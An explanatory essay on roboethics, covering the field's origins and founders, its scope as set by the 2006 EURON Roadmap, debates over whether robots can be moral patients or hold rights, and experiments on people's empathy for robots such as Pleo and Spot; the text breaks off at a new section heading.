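# Roboethics: what the field covers and how far it rests on human empathy for human-like machines

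## What is roboethics, and where did it come from?

Roboethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how people design, make, use and treat robots. Applied ethics applies general moral questions, such as who is responsible for a harm, to a particular line of work, as medical ethics does for doctors and nurses. Roboethics does this for the engineers who build robots, the companies that sell them, and the hospitals, armies and families that use them. Many authors call the same field "robot ethics", though that phrase has other meanings. The name "roboethics" dates from 2002, and the field's first conference took place in 2004.

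### Robots, and who counts morally

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920. It comes from *robota*, a Czech word for serf labour. Engineers use the word in a more technical sense. In *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio and his colleague Fiorella Operto, of the School of Robotics in Genoa, define a robot as an autonomous machine that can do a variety of tasks, gathers information about its surroundings and uses that information to follow instructions (Veruggio and Operto, 2010). "Autonomous" here means that the machine computes most of its next steps without a person steering it, not that it has free will. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a living room and finds its way round the sofa fits the definition, unlike one that somebody pushes.

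A social robot is a robot of any shape built to interact with people in ways they read as social. *Integrative Robo-Ethics* (Fleres, Veling and colleagues, 2023) describes such machines as "social partners" that communicate through signals like our own and take on work such as coaching, teaching, therapy and assistance. A well-known example is Paro, a robot pet designed by the Japanese roboticist Takanori Shibata to look like a baby seal. A humanoid robot is one whose body resembles the human body. Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid with a head, two arms and two legs, is also a social robot when it talks to patients. A humanoid that only moves crates in an empty warehouse is not a social robot. The term "human-like" can therefore refer to a machine's body or to its behaviour.

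Roboethics often uses three terms from moral philosophy. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be responsible for what it does, like a driver who runs a red light. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A newborn baby is a moral patient, although nobody would blame it for anything. Moral standing means counting morally for one's own sake. Most people think a dog has moral standing and a parked car does not, since kicking the car wrongs its owner rather than the car.

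Some philosophers require much less of a moral agent. *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006) summarises the position of Luciano Floridi, who counts anything that can perform actions for good or evil as a moral agent, whether or not it has free will, mental states or responsibility. He counts anything that others can act upon for good or evil as a moral patient. Floridi calls this "mind-less morality". It makes it possible to discuss what a machine does without first settling whether it has a mind. But it also means a robot could be a moral agent without being responsible for anything. The usual definition of moral agency includes responsibility, which is what most people have in mind when they ask whether a robot is to blame.

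Empathy is sharing or grasping what another being seems to feel, while sympathy is concern for another's welfare. If a friend shuts her finger in a door, wincing as though the finger were your own is empathy, and wanting her to be all right is sympathy. The two often occur together, but a nurse can be concerned for a patient without feeling any of the patient's pain. Researchers also define empathy in different ways, so a finding about it means little unless we know what they measured.

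Anthropomorphism, by contrast, is attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human, as when someone says that a printer hates them. People can do this without feeling anything for the printer. Veruggio and Operto worry that robotics encourages anthropomorphism because engineers borrow words like "intelligence", "emotion" and "intention" from human psychology. Veruggio proposes writing "intelligence*" when describing robots, with the star marking that the property belongs to an artefact. Without some such reminder, he thinks, people slip into reasoning like "dogs have four legs, this thing has four legs, therefore this thing is a dog". The notation keeps the choice of words from settling whether robots have feelings, but it does not prove that they lack them.

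### From Asimov to Genoa

The subject first appeared in fiction. In March 1942 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published "Runaround", a short story in which Isaac Asimov set out three laws for robots. A robot must not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws. Asimov later added a law that took priority over all three, requiring robots to protect humanity as a whole. He devised these laws for stories and applied them to the machines themselves, whereas roboethics as Veruggio conceived it addresses the people who build robots.

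Veruggio says in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006) that he coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. Other writers also credit him with it, including in *The Quest for Roboethics*, a survey of work on the ethical aspects of robots. Part of his aim was to have roboticists start discussing the ethics of their work before an accident or scandal forced them to. In *The Birth of Roboethics* (2005), he writes that nuclear physics and genetic engineering had faced the ethical consequences of their research only after dramatic events, when a shocked public in many countries demanded that the work stop or come under serious control. He expected the same to happen to robotics. Joseph Rotblat, the nuclear physicist and Nobel laureate, had already warned of thinking machines that replicate themselves. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* magazine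 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species.

The public discussion of roboethics began at a symposium at Villa Nobel in Sanremo on 30 and 31 January 2004. According to the organisers' closing report, *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), Veruggio's Scuola di Robotica ran the symposium with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome. Hirochika Inoue, one of the founders of Japanese humanoid robotics, led a delegation from Japan, and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology came from the United States. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists also took part. At the closing round table, Kazuo Tanie, president of the robotics society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, suggested that the society create an ad hoc committee, and Henrik Christensen, coordinator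 of the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), suggested a workshop.

Daniela Cerqui, one of the anthropologists present, listened to the two days of debate and sorted the roboticists by their attitude to ethics. Some were not interested, because they regarded their work as strictly technical and did not think they had any social or moral responsibility for it. Others cared about short-term questions, which they put in terms of "good" and "bad". They thought, for instance, that a robot should respect social conventions or help elderly people. Veruggio cautions that these ideas of "good" and "bad" reflect the values of today's industrialised countries. The remaining roboticists thought about the long term and the whole world. They worried about the gap between rich and poor countries, or between young and old, and wondered whether rich countries should develop robotics differently to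 make it more useful to poor ones.

Cerqui's classification is one observer's impression of one meeting and comes without numbers. People who travel to a symposium on ethics are also hardly typical of their profession. A later study by Fleres and colleagues offers a partial check. Between 2017 and 2019, a philosopher on the team spent time in four robotics laboratories in Britain, France and Italy, gave a seminar on proposed European rules for robots, and collected questionnaires from 57 people, most of them robotics researchers. Only about a third said they had met an ethical dilemma in developing robots. Asked who is liable for a robot's behaviour, 62 percent answered that several parties share the responsibility, while 15 percent placed it chiefly on themselves. Fleres and colleagues conclude that roboticists do care about the ethical implications of their work. I would conclude only that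 a purely technical attitude did not prevail among these respondents, who had just attended a seminar on ethics and regulation.

That same winter, participants at the International Robot Fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration. IRI's *Roboethics*, a web page by a robotics institute in Barcelona, dates it to 25 February 2004. The signatories expected the next generation of robots to coexist with human beings as partners, assist them both physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. They also called for standards that would make robots more acceptable to the public, and for public bodies to adopt robots early. The declaration reads more like an industry's statement of hopes than a code of ethics, since it lays no duty on any designer or manufacturer. But the word "psychologically" shows that the signatories already expected robots to affect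 people's feelings as well as help with physical tasks.

Both of the Sanremo proposals were acted on. The IEEE's robotics society set up its committee on roboethics in 2004, and the committee held a workshop in Barcelona the following year. EURON paid for a longer meeting. Veruggio had first announced it for Rome in October 2005, but it took place in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The meeting produced the Roboethics Roadmap, a survey of the ethical issues in robotics with contributions from more than 50 scientists and scholars.

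### Three senses of "robot ethics"

By this time "robot ethics" could mean at least three things: the ethics of the people involved with robots, which is roboethics proper; the moral code that programmers build into a robot; or ethical reasoning that a robot does for itself, understanding its choices and taking responsibility for them.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a Nao robot to remind patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot must decide whether to try again later or notify an overseer, such as a doctor. According to UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news site, the robot has to weigh its duties to secure the medicine's benefit for the patient, prevent the harm that might come from missing it, and respect the patient's wishes. Philosophers call these *prima facie* duties, meaning each holds unless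 a weightier one overrides it.

Suppose the patient is an elderly man who lives alone and has just refused his evening tablet. The questions in roboethics proper concern the people involved. Did he agree to a machine that can report him? Who may read the record of his refusals? If the robot stays silent and he falls ill, is the manufacturer, the programmer or the clinic to blame? Why is a machine looking after him instead of a nurse or a daughter?

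Another sort of problem with the built-in code is deciding how many refusals, and how much risk to the patient's health, should lead the robot to call the doctor. The Andersons had ethicists judge particular dilemmas, then used machine learning to extract a general principle from those judgments. To make this possible, the programmers describe each available action by how much harm, benefit or respect for the patient it involves. For example, keeping quiet about a missed dose might carry one degree of harm, while reporting it might show less respect for his wishes. The robot then acts on the principle without any awareness that it is doing ethics. If it fails to call when it should have, one can say that it broke its code, but the fault belongs to a person or to a faulty part.

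The Andersons' design does not require a robot that reasons ethically in its own right. Such a robot would understand why a man's refusal deserves respect, could decide to keep his confidence, and would have to answer for the result. It would be a full moral agent, and at least some of the responsibility would pass to it from its makers.

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines themselves act in morally acceptable ways, so it includes the code in the Nao robot. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) argue that the subject matters because what machines do already has ethical consequences, and neglecting this could have serious repercussions. Even simple tasks can raise moral questions. In the introduction to a book of the same name, they discuss a care robot that promises to remind a woman when her favourite show is on. Keeping promises is a moral matter, and the robot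 may be unable to tell when a more important duty should come first.

In the 2010 interview, Veruggio insists that roboethics is the human ethics of designers, manufacturers and users, not an "ethical chip" in the hardware or ethical behaviour in the software. In practice, the boundary between roboethics and machine ethics is less clear. Somebody has to choose which ethicists to consult about the missed tablet and decide that the resulting principle is good enough to use in a sick man's bedroom. Those choices are human conduct, so roboethics has good reason to cover them. The technical work of getting the robot to follow the principle can be left to machine ethics.

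Authors also disagree about what belongs in each part of the field. IRI divides it in three too, but places a robot's capacity for moral reasoning under machine ethics and keeps its last heading for speculative matters, including robots' rights. Veruggio at one point used "Robot-Ethics", with a hyphen, for technical safety procedures, whereas Fleres and colleagues use it for the study of robots as ethical agents. By 2011, much of the literature used "machine ethics", "machine morality", "roboethics" and "robot ethics" as near-synonyms, so readers have to check what each author is discussing.

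### A field about people, and feelings about machines

The founders define roboethics in terms of human responsibility, and they treat feelings for machines as one of the things to be responsible about. Veruggio's 2006 paper lists emotional bonds with machines among the field's issues, along with addiction to technology and unequal access to it. In the interview, he grants that long interaction can produce attachment and that a machine with a physical body influences the human mind more than a virtual creature does. But he insists, "It is the human who feels emotions, not the robot!" He adds that attributing emotions to the robot is itself one of these human emotions.

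Yet there is also a claim that the whole field rests on such feelings, particularly on people's empathy for machines that resemble them. This is puzzling, because the field's founder regards the robot's emotions as a misunderstanding. The claim also conflates several questions. Suppose a woman winces when she sees a man kick a robot dog. She may wince from empathy, from surprise, or from dislike of the man. If it is empathy, it may explain why she later wonders whether a robot can have moral standing. Even then, it would still have to be shown that her reaction gives her or anyone else a reason to think the man wronged the robot.

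## What does roboethics cover, and what did its founders leave out?

The Genoa meeting of 2006 produced the first systematic list of what roboethics should deal with. *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) describes the list as a preliminary and incomplete classification of sensitive problems, open to correction as the technology changes. The participants did not issue a declaration of principles because they did not think they had the authority to do so. The organisers had chosen them partly for their interest in applied ethics and their part in earlier events on the subject, so the Roadmap records the views of people who already thought the field mattered.

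Most of the problems it lists concern what robots, and the people responsible for them, may do to human beings. The contributors deliberately left out almost everything about how people may treat robots.

### Eight fields of robotics

The Roadmap sorts robots into eight fields, taken with few changes from the classification EURON already used to plan robotics research. For each field, it gives short lists of benefits, problems and recommendations.

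| Field | Examples | One of the problems | One of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Care assistants, museum guides | Unpredictable behaviour | A recorder like an aircraft's black box |
| Advanced production systems | Welding and painting arms | Lost jobs | Retraining for workers |
| Robot servants and intelligent homes | Cleaners, babysitters, networked houses | Technology addiction | Monitoring the mental health of lonely people |
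| Network robotics | Teams of robots linked through the internet | Hacking | New standards for fault tolerance |
| Outdoor robotics | Mining trucks, tractors, spacecraft | Conversion of civilian robots into weapons | Research on the effects on nature |
| Health care and life quality | Surgical robots, artificial limbs | Breakdowns that could kill a patient | Joint committees with bioethicists |
| Military robotics | Autonomous tanks, robot soldiers | Doubt about who is liable for crimes | Public debate |
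| Edutainment | Robot toys, building kits, sexual robots | Confusion between real and imaginary | Psychologists to monitor the effects on children |

Humanoids are the odd entry because the word refers to body shape, while the other headings refer to places or kinds of work. A humanoid soldier falls under military robotics and a humanoid housekeeper under robot servants. Veruggio explains that humanoids combine almost all the characteristics of other robots and so raise nearly all the same problems. This engineering point does not depend on any feeling that a human shape arouses, and a welding arm or a mining truck belongs to roboethics as fully as a humanoid does.

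The contributors rarely weigh one item against another. Under military robotics, they list as a benefit that a robot soldier would behave without emotion and might be more ethical than a human one. A few lines later, they list as a problem that the robot cannot cope with the complexity of a battlefield. A robot that cannot make out what is happening around it is unlikely to act more ethically than a soldier who can, but the contributors don't discuss this conflict.

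### Principles from older fields

Roboethics borrowed many of its concepts from computer ethics. The Roadmap adopts the PAPA scheme, which stands for privacy, accuracy, property and access. Suppose a robot helps an old man out of bed and keeps a record of his falls. Privacy concerns whether he has to let the robot record his falls. Accuracy concerns who must correct the record if the robot counts a dropped pillow as a fall, and who must compensate him for any harm. Property concerns who owns the record and could sell it, and access concerns whether his doctor or his insurer has a right to see it.

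The four issues in PAPA (privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility) all concern information. A robot can also physically injure people, so Veruggio adds the engineering ethics rule that the public's safety, health and welfare come first.

He also advises professionals to follow the precautionary principle, as worded in the 1998 Wingspread Statement. When an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. For example, if some psychologists suspected that toddlers who spend their days with a robot minder learn to speak late, but nobody had done a proper study, a manufacturer following the principle would limit the hours instead of waiting for the results.

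The principle does not specify how strong the suspicion must be or how burdensome the precaution may be. Guglielmo Tamburrini, one of the contributors, adds that precaution should not paralyse science and technology, but he does not say how much precaution would be too much. Veruggio derives further rules from the principle, including informed consent and data protection, without showing how they follow. Informed consent seems to rest on something else, since the old man has a right to decide who records him even if the recording is harmless. The Wingspread wording also covers only threats to people and the environment, not threats to robots.

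### A humanoid in the home

The chapter on humanoids opens the classification, and Veruggio presented most of it again at a conference on humanoid robots later in 2006. He expected humanoids to be expensive and delicate, so people would use them where a human shape was needed, for example to look after children and old people, to guide museum visitors, to advertise products or for sex. In the conference version, he relayed a forecast that people would live with humanoids in a "not so distant future", and that some would look so human that people could mistake them for humans in certain situations.

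We can test the chapter against an invented case set twenty years later, in 2026. A man buys a humanoid robot for his mother, Rosa, who is eighty and lives alone. It folds her laundry, fetches her glasses and talks to her. It learns from what its cameras record in her house, and when it gets stuck, an employee of the manufacturer controls it over the internet.

Several of the benefits still fit Rosa's case. The contributors reported that Japanese society looked to humanoids to keep old people active without burdening others, and Rosa's son has bought one for much the same reason. They expected humanoids to behave like "true and reliable companions", and he at least hopes this one will. They also thought a human shape would be useful wherever a task requires one. This fits too, because Rosa's stairs and door handles suit a human body, although the contributors stated the advantage of leaving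 the surroundings unchanged only for robot soldiers. Their promise of help with very difficult tasks fits badly, because folding a towel is difficult only for the robot. Another expected benefit, that humanoid laboratories would produce better platforms for studying the human body, is irrelevant to Rosa.

The technical problems remain more relevant today than the benefits. The robot may misjudge whether it has put a pan down safely. Because it learns, its designers cannot foresee everything it will do. If it scalds Rosa, someone will have to trace how it came to tip the pan. A burglar might take control of it and make it open the front door.

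The recommendations need the most revision. The contributors wanted robots to carry serial numbers, as cars do. Rosa can learn from a serial number which machine scalded her, but not whether the software or the employee in a distant office was moving the arm, which she needs to know to complain to the right people. The recommended black box would show which it was. It would be less useful for explaining a decision by software that has learned from examples, because a log of images and motor commands shows what the robot did but not why.

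The contributors also wanted operators to be able to limit a robot's autonomy when they cannot guarantee that it will behave correctly. In Rosa's house the operator could be Rosa, her son or the employee, and they may disagree. To protect privacy, the chapter recommends encryption and passwords. These keep strangers from seeing the video of Rosa's bedroom, but the manufacturer still has access, because its employee has to see the video to steer the robot. PAPA is more helpful here because it raises the question of whether Rosa herself agreed to this or only her son did.

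The list of psychological problems includes attachment, fear, panic, confusion between real and artificial, and a feeling of subordination to robots. Attachment is the most likely for Rosa, and it becomes more serious if the manufacturer charges a monthly fee that it can raise once she is fond of the machine. The contributors also warned that humanoids could be used to control people well before any humanoid became conscious. Rosa's son, for example, might well use the cameras to check whether she has gone out or how much wine she has drunk.

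Suppose Rosa's grandson kicks the robot down the stairs. According to the chapter, he has damaged his grandmother's property and might have hurt somebody below. The chapter's lists don't help decide whether he has wronged the robot. That depends partly on what you think a robot is, which the contributors disagreed about.

### Four conceptions of a robot

Veruggio reports that many people consider robots to be merely machines, however sophisticated and useful. They think robots will never have consciousness, free will, or more autonomy than their designers built into them. On this view, Rosa's grandson has broken an expensive appliance, and roboethics is a kind of engineering ethics, comparable to the ethics of building bridges.

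José María Galván, who wrote about the ethics of technology before the word "roboethics" came into use, sees an ethical dimension in the robot itself. He thinks technology, like language, is one of the ways in which humans differ from animals, rather than an addition to them. He sees humanoid robots as symbolic devices through which people extend their powers and act with charity. If he is right, the kick might show contempt for the care that the son meant to give his mother. But the contempt would be for a human purpose that the robot embodies, so it would not follow that the boy wronged the robot.

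Luciano Floridi's definition of a moral patient is broader and does not require a mind. Someone who accepts it can say that the boy did something morally bad to the robot. But the robot may have felt nothing, so the definition doesn't settle how troubling the act should be.

J. Storrs Hall predicts that people will create machines with consciences, superior to humans both morally and intellectually. He expects these machines to be a new species, and humanity to be better for having made them. Kicking one of them down the stairs would presumably be at least as bad as doing it to a person. But Hall's prediction is about future machines, so it doesn't show that Rosa's laundry-folder has a conscience.

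Some of the four conceptions are compatible. One can think that Rosa's robot is only a machine and also that it expresses her son's affection. The one direct contradiction is between Hall and those who say that robots will never be conscious. Veruggio asks roboethicists to take all four into account and does not choose among them, but the scope he sets for the field best suits the view that robots are only machines. On that view, an ethics for designers, manufacturers and users can cover everything, but if Floridi or Hall is right, it leaves out part of the subject.

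### What the founders set aside

The contributors looked only about ten years ahead, at developments they could reasonably infer from the robotics of 2006. Veruggio considers it premature, within that period, to discuss whether robots might develop consciousness, free will, self-consciousness, a sense of dignity or emotions. The contributors therefore did not examine whether people should stop treating robots as slaves, or whether robots must have "the same respect, rights and dignity we owe to human workers".

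Veruggio addressed the ethics of the people who design, manufacture and use robots, and left aside any ethics of the robot's own. He knew of papers suggesting that robots might one day be moral beings equal or even superior to humans, but he thought military robots, terrorism and implants in the human body were urgent enough to come first.

This argument is about timing and priorities. The Roadmap postpones the question of whether a robot could have a claim on anyone, but never argues that it couldn't, and the ten years ended in 2016. Nor does the Roadmap limit its concern to human beings, since its list of ethical issues includes "animal welfare".

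The argument also justifies only part of what the founders left out. The question of how people should treat a conscious robot can wait until somebody has a prospect of building one. But people already had unconscious robots at home that behaved as if they were in pain, so how to treat those was already a practical question. According to the Roadmap, Sony had sold more than 150,000 Aibo robot dogs since 1999, at more than $2,000 each. Aibo could whimper. Whether a child who kicked one in 2006 did something bad, and on whose account it was bad, did not depend on any forecast about machine consciousness.

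The founders could not keep the subject out entirely. Veruggio calls robots "the first alien intelligence" that humanity will meet, though he explains elsewhere that he uses words like "self knowledge" and "autonomy" only in their engineering sense. The Roadmap lists as an open question whether it is right for robots to express "emotion", which is a question about what engineers should build. In a journal article later that year, Veruggio and Operto ask instead whether it is right to talk about the emotions, consciousness and personality of robots. Deciding how to talk about robots doesn't settle how to build them. Rosa's son could refuse to say that the robot is pleased to see his mother and still have bought her one that smiles when she comes in.

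### Affection as a problem and a benefit

The contributors set aside the robot's feelings and treat people's feelings chiefly as a hazard. They list anthropomorphism and emotional bonds with machines among the problems that robotics inherits from earlier industrial revolutions. Under edutainment, they add attachment to sexual robots and children losing touch with the real world.

But the contributors also count affection among the benefits, sometimes in the same chapter. They hope robot toys can be companions to children, and that an only child might find a "friend" or "brother" in one. They do not explain how to tell this welcome companionship from the attachment they want psychologists to monitor. A boy who treats a robot as his brother may be less lonely, and may therefore go out less to find other children.

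Affection is not the basis of the field in either role. The contributors never say that people need roboethics because they feel for robots, or that such feelings give a robot any claim. The passage that comes closest to linking the field with human likeness is about why people build humanoids. Veruggio writes that humanoids answer "an old dream of humanity" and spring from "psycho-anthropological" motives as well as practical ones. That may well be true of the engineers, but people can want to make a machine in their own image out of curiosity, ambition or vanity, without feeling any empathy for it.

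### Europe and Japan

Veruggio thinks that the dream differs between cultures. He writes that Europeans want to create a mechanical being in human shape, whereas the Japanese want to replicate nature carefully in all its forms. He also writes that classic European literature repeatedly features automata that rebel, while Japanese mythology always presents machines as beneficial and friendly. He asks roboethicists to analyse the difference, but he gives no evidence for it.

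The philosopher Rafael Capurro uses Japan as his example in *The Quest for Roboethics*, and some of the material he collects supports Veruggio. Naho Kitano connects the Japanese welcome for robots with animism, the belief that objects can have spirits, and with *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics. But Stefan Krebs has studied the ethical conflicts between humans and robots in Japanese comics, including *Astro Boy*. Comics are not mythology, so Krebs does not refute Veruggio outright. Still, the engineers of 2006 had grown up with these comics, and the machines in them do not always live in harmony with people.

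Not all Japanese roboticists see a spirit in the machine. Hiroshi Kobayashi of the Tokyo University of Science developed Saya, a robot that looks human. According to a news report that Capurro quotes, Kobayashi said that such robots are a big hit with young children and the elderly, and that children even start crying when they are scolded. Yet he also called Saya "just a tool" with no intelligence, no ability to learn and no identity.

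Economics may explain part of what looks like a cultural acceptance of robots in Japan. The Japanese government expected the workforce to shrink by 16 percent by 2030, and the country was reluctant to consider large-scale immigration. A Japanese think tank, the Machine Industry Memorial Foundation, estimated that robots could fill the jobs of 3.5 million people by 2025 and save 2.1 trillion yen, about $21 billion, in insurance payments for the elderly. These pressures gave the government reasons to promote robots regardless of the country's myths. Takao Kobayashi, who worked on the study, listed "the mindsets of people" among the remaining obstacles, along with price and performance, which suggests that the Japanese did not accept robots as a matter of course.

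The contrast is at best a tendency in some stories, and none of this material measures how Japanese and European people feel about robots. Capurro himself says the comparative ethics of robots is still at an early stage.

Capurro takes a firmer position on robots' claims than Veruggio, who put the subject off for ten years. Capurro would drop it for good, and he considers it a waste of time to develop a theory in which robots are moral beings. He writes in *The Quest for Roboethics* that human beings die while robots break down, and he wants roboticists to start from this difference rather than from any similarity between the two.

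### The question returns

Despite this exclusion, the treatment of robots became part of the subject before the end of 2006. That December the *International Review of Information Ethics* published an issue on robotics, in which Veruggio and Operto repeated that it was premature to discuss the respect and rights owed to robots. In the same issue the philosopher Peter Asaro wrote that "ethics in robotics" can mean the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, or the ethics of how people treat them. His abstract, which Capurro reproduces in *The Quest for Roboethics*, recommends an approach that addresses all three.

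Asaro wants to consider robots as socio-technical systems, meaning the machine together with the people and institutions around it. He also imagines a continuum from things with no moral agency to fully autonomous moral agents, along which robots might move gradually as they become more capable. If he is right, there may be no single point at which the questions the Roadmap postponed need to be answered.

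Including the treatment of robots does not commit Asaro to robot rights. His main interest is in the practical problems of preventing robots from doing harm and people from unjustly avoiding responsibility for what they do, and he looks to legal theory for help. Someone who followed him could forbid Rosa's grandson to kick the robot, and do so only for the sake of the boy or his grandmother.

John Sullins, writing in the same issue, does take a position, setting three requirements for a robot to be a moral agent. It must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. Its behaviour must make sense only if one ascribes to it some intention to do good or harm. Its behaviour must also show that it understands its responsibility to other moral agents. Sullins argues that a robot that met all three would have moral rights as well as responsibilities, whether or not it was a person.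 In his abstract, he bases these rights on what the robot can do, not on suffering or an onlooker's sympathy.

Others kept to the founders' boundary for longer, and in 2011 robots' own claims were still not a respectable subject for roboethics. Researchers who surveyed the ethics of robotics for engineers that year chose not to discuss whether robots might one day claim legal or social rights, a worry they grouped with the fear that robots might annihilate mankind. They concentrated on responsibility for harm, care robots and weapons. But people's moral reactions to robots had become a respectable subject, and the researchers reported experiments in which children said whether it was all right to throw a robot dog away.

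Five years later those claims were in a textbook, Spyros Tzafestas's *Roboethics* (2016). Its contents page, which Capurro also reproduces, lists a section on robot rights in the chapter that introduces roboethics as a branch of applied ethics.

### An older literature

Academic discussion of whether artificial beings deserve moral consideration began more than forty years before Veruggio called the subject premature. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) traces this discussion, using "AI rights" as shorthand for the subject. At a conference whose proceedings appeared in 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared intelligent machines with slaves, but only to ask how useful a clever slave can be. He did not suppose that people would feel any moral responsibility for a machine's welfare. In the same volume, the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined "Societies for the Prevention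 of Cruelty to Robots". He proposed teaching a robot English and teaching it not to lie, then asking it whether it was a person, and he would count the first robot to answer yes as one.

In 1964 another philosopher, Hilary Putnam, wrote that "the civil rights of robots" might become a real problem much sooner than anyone then expected. Putnam was mainly interested in how to talk about human minds, and he used robots as a borderline case that might clarify this. He came to the idea of robot rights through a puzzle about consciousness, and did not need to feel pity for an actual machine to get there.

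Harris also ran keyword searches on the full text of 270 of the 294 relevant publications that an earlier systematic review had identified. The phrase "science fiction" appears in 101 of the 270 (37.4 percent). Asimov's name appears in 71, Frankenstein in 30 and *Star Trek* in 23. Čapek's *R.U.R.*, in which a Humanity League protests against the exploitation of robots, appears in 19.

These counts show little more than which stories scholars mention. Harris did not check by hand that each hit referred to the work he had in mind. His search for "Bladerunner" found four publications, but it could have missed any that spelled the film's title correctly, as two words. A mention also does not show that a story influenced the scholar. Many scholars may cite Asimov for his three laws, which give robots no protection against people.

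According to Harris, machine ethics, roboethics and research on human-robot interaction began contributing to this literature in the early 2000s. He dates the contribution of moral and social psychology, which includes the study of how people judge and react to such beings, only from the late 2000s. By then roboethics already had its name, its committee and its Roadmap. Empathy may still have moved some of the people involved, but the founders did not build on a body of psychological findings about it.

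The literature has grown rapidly since. Harris suggests that influential publications, the spread of robots and AI, and events in the news may all have contributed, but he does not claim to have separated their effects. He works for the Sentience Institute and writes partly to help people who want to increase interest in AI rights. He considered mainly works in English. He found that researchers on the topic often seemed unaware of each other. For example, Steve Petersen, writing about robot servants in 2007, called the subject "strangely neglected", but Harris points out that Petersen missed several existing lines of work on it.

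### Responsible robotics

By 2016 some researchers were defining the scope of the field differently, under the name of responsible robotics. *The Quest for Roboethics* includes an interview with the organisers of a conference on social robots held that year at Aarhus University in Denmark, where the philosopher Johanna Seibt leads a research group. The topics for speakers included what people's ethical relations towards robots should be, "if any", a question the founders had kept off their agenda.

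Their main concern was still human beings. They hold that people have a strong, biologically based tendency to interpret their dealings with robots as social. A designer who chooses how a robot looks and moves therefore also chooses what people are likely to feel about it. The organisers call this a kind of cultural engineering and warn that it can amount to manipulation, though they think designers could also use it to support values such as autonomy and justice. They want philosophers, anthropologists and other humanities scholars to help design social robots from the start, and they judge a social robot by whether it helps people achieve what is good in a human life.

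Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology, takes a similar approach to nursing robots. She builds the values of good care into their design to find the limits within which hospitals may use them, rather than rejecting the robots or approving them for every purpose.

Under the Aarhus researchers' approach, the designers are responsible for Rosa's affection because they chose to give the robot a face and have it remember her name, and they could have chosen otherwise. The Roadmap treated attachment as a side effect for psychologists to monitor once the robot was in the house.

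## Do people feel empathy for robots?

In a February 2015 video, employees of Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company, kicked a robot dog called Spot to show that it could regain its balance. Some viewers felt sorry for it. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, quotes several of their comments, including "Poor Spot!" and "Kicking a dog, even a robot dog, just seems wrong". Later that year, somebody in Philadelphia ripped the head and arms off HitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot. One person responded that America should "sit in the corner" and think about what it had done. HitchBOT's makers tweeted in its name that its love for humans would never fade.

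These comments show that some people wrote kind things about a machine, but not how many others saw the same footage and felt nothing. Not every comment expresses pity, either. Another viewer wrote that Spot would remember the kicks and that this was how the robot uprising starts, which sounds more like fear of revenge, or a joke. People who mourned HitchBOT may have been sorry for the robot, or angry that a stranger had spoiled a friendly experiment. Its makers wrote its farewell message, so anyone touched by it was responding to a human author.

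Psychologists have tried to find out what such people feel, but they disagree about what counts as empathy. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a review, describes empathy as sharing experiences and feeling compassion, which combines empathy with sympathy. *Empathic embarrassment towards non-human agents in virtual environments* gives a common definition of empathy as an emotion felt on another's behalf that fits the other's emotion. This definition is hard to apply to robots. Spot had no emotion, so a viewer can at most share one that she attributes to it. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019), in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot on empathy for pain*, use a looser definition, which covers perceiving another's emotional state and reacting to it with either sympathy or distress of one's own. Under this definition, a viewer who only wants the video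 to stop could count as empathic, even if she doesn't care what happens to Spot.

### A robot dinosaur on film

Many later researchers cite an experiment with Pleo, a toy robot shaped like a baby dinosaur and about as big as a small dog. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, showed each participant two videos, one of a person treating Pleo kindly and one of a person torturing it. Forty people took part, according to Nature World News (2013). Some had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, while the rest had never seen one. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* adds that Pleo purred and babbled when the person was affectionate, and made crying and choking noises when the person hurt it.

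The participants reported more negative and fewer positive feelings after the torture video, and they expressed concern for the robot. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues also measured higher physiological arousal during the video, using skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly.

Asking people how they feel is the most direct way to learn about their conscious feelings. But a student who has just watched a film of Pleo, the robot dinosaur, being tortured can guess what the psychologist expects to hear, and may not want to seem callous. If she says she feels worse than before, she might dislike the torturer or hate to see someone wreck a nice toy, rather than feel sorry for Pleo. Her answers about concern for Pleo are better evidence of sympathy, though she may still be giving the answer she thinks is decent.

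Skin conductance is much harder to fake, but it measures how strongly someone reacts, not what kind of reaction they have. A slamming door will raise it too. The choking noises might have raised it even in a viewer who felt nothing for Pleo, because choking sounds unpleasant. To rule this out, researchers would have to play the same noises without the robot, or show the same violence against something silent.

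Researchers later repeated the comparison with 62 viewers and coded the movements of their facial muscles. The viewers again reported feeling worse after the torture video, and they more often made facial movements associated with unpleasant feelings while it played. This makes it less likely that people were only giving polite answers, but it doesn't show what they found unpleasant.

In the original experiment, playing with Pleo for ten minutes made no difference to participants' reactions. But if the forty participants were split evenly, each group had only about twenty people, enough to reliably detect only a large difference. The result is therefore weak evidence that people don't need to know a robot to feel for it.

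### Looking for empathy in the brain

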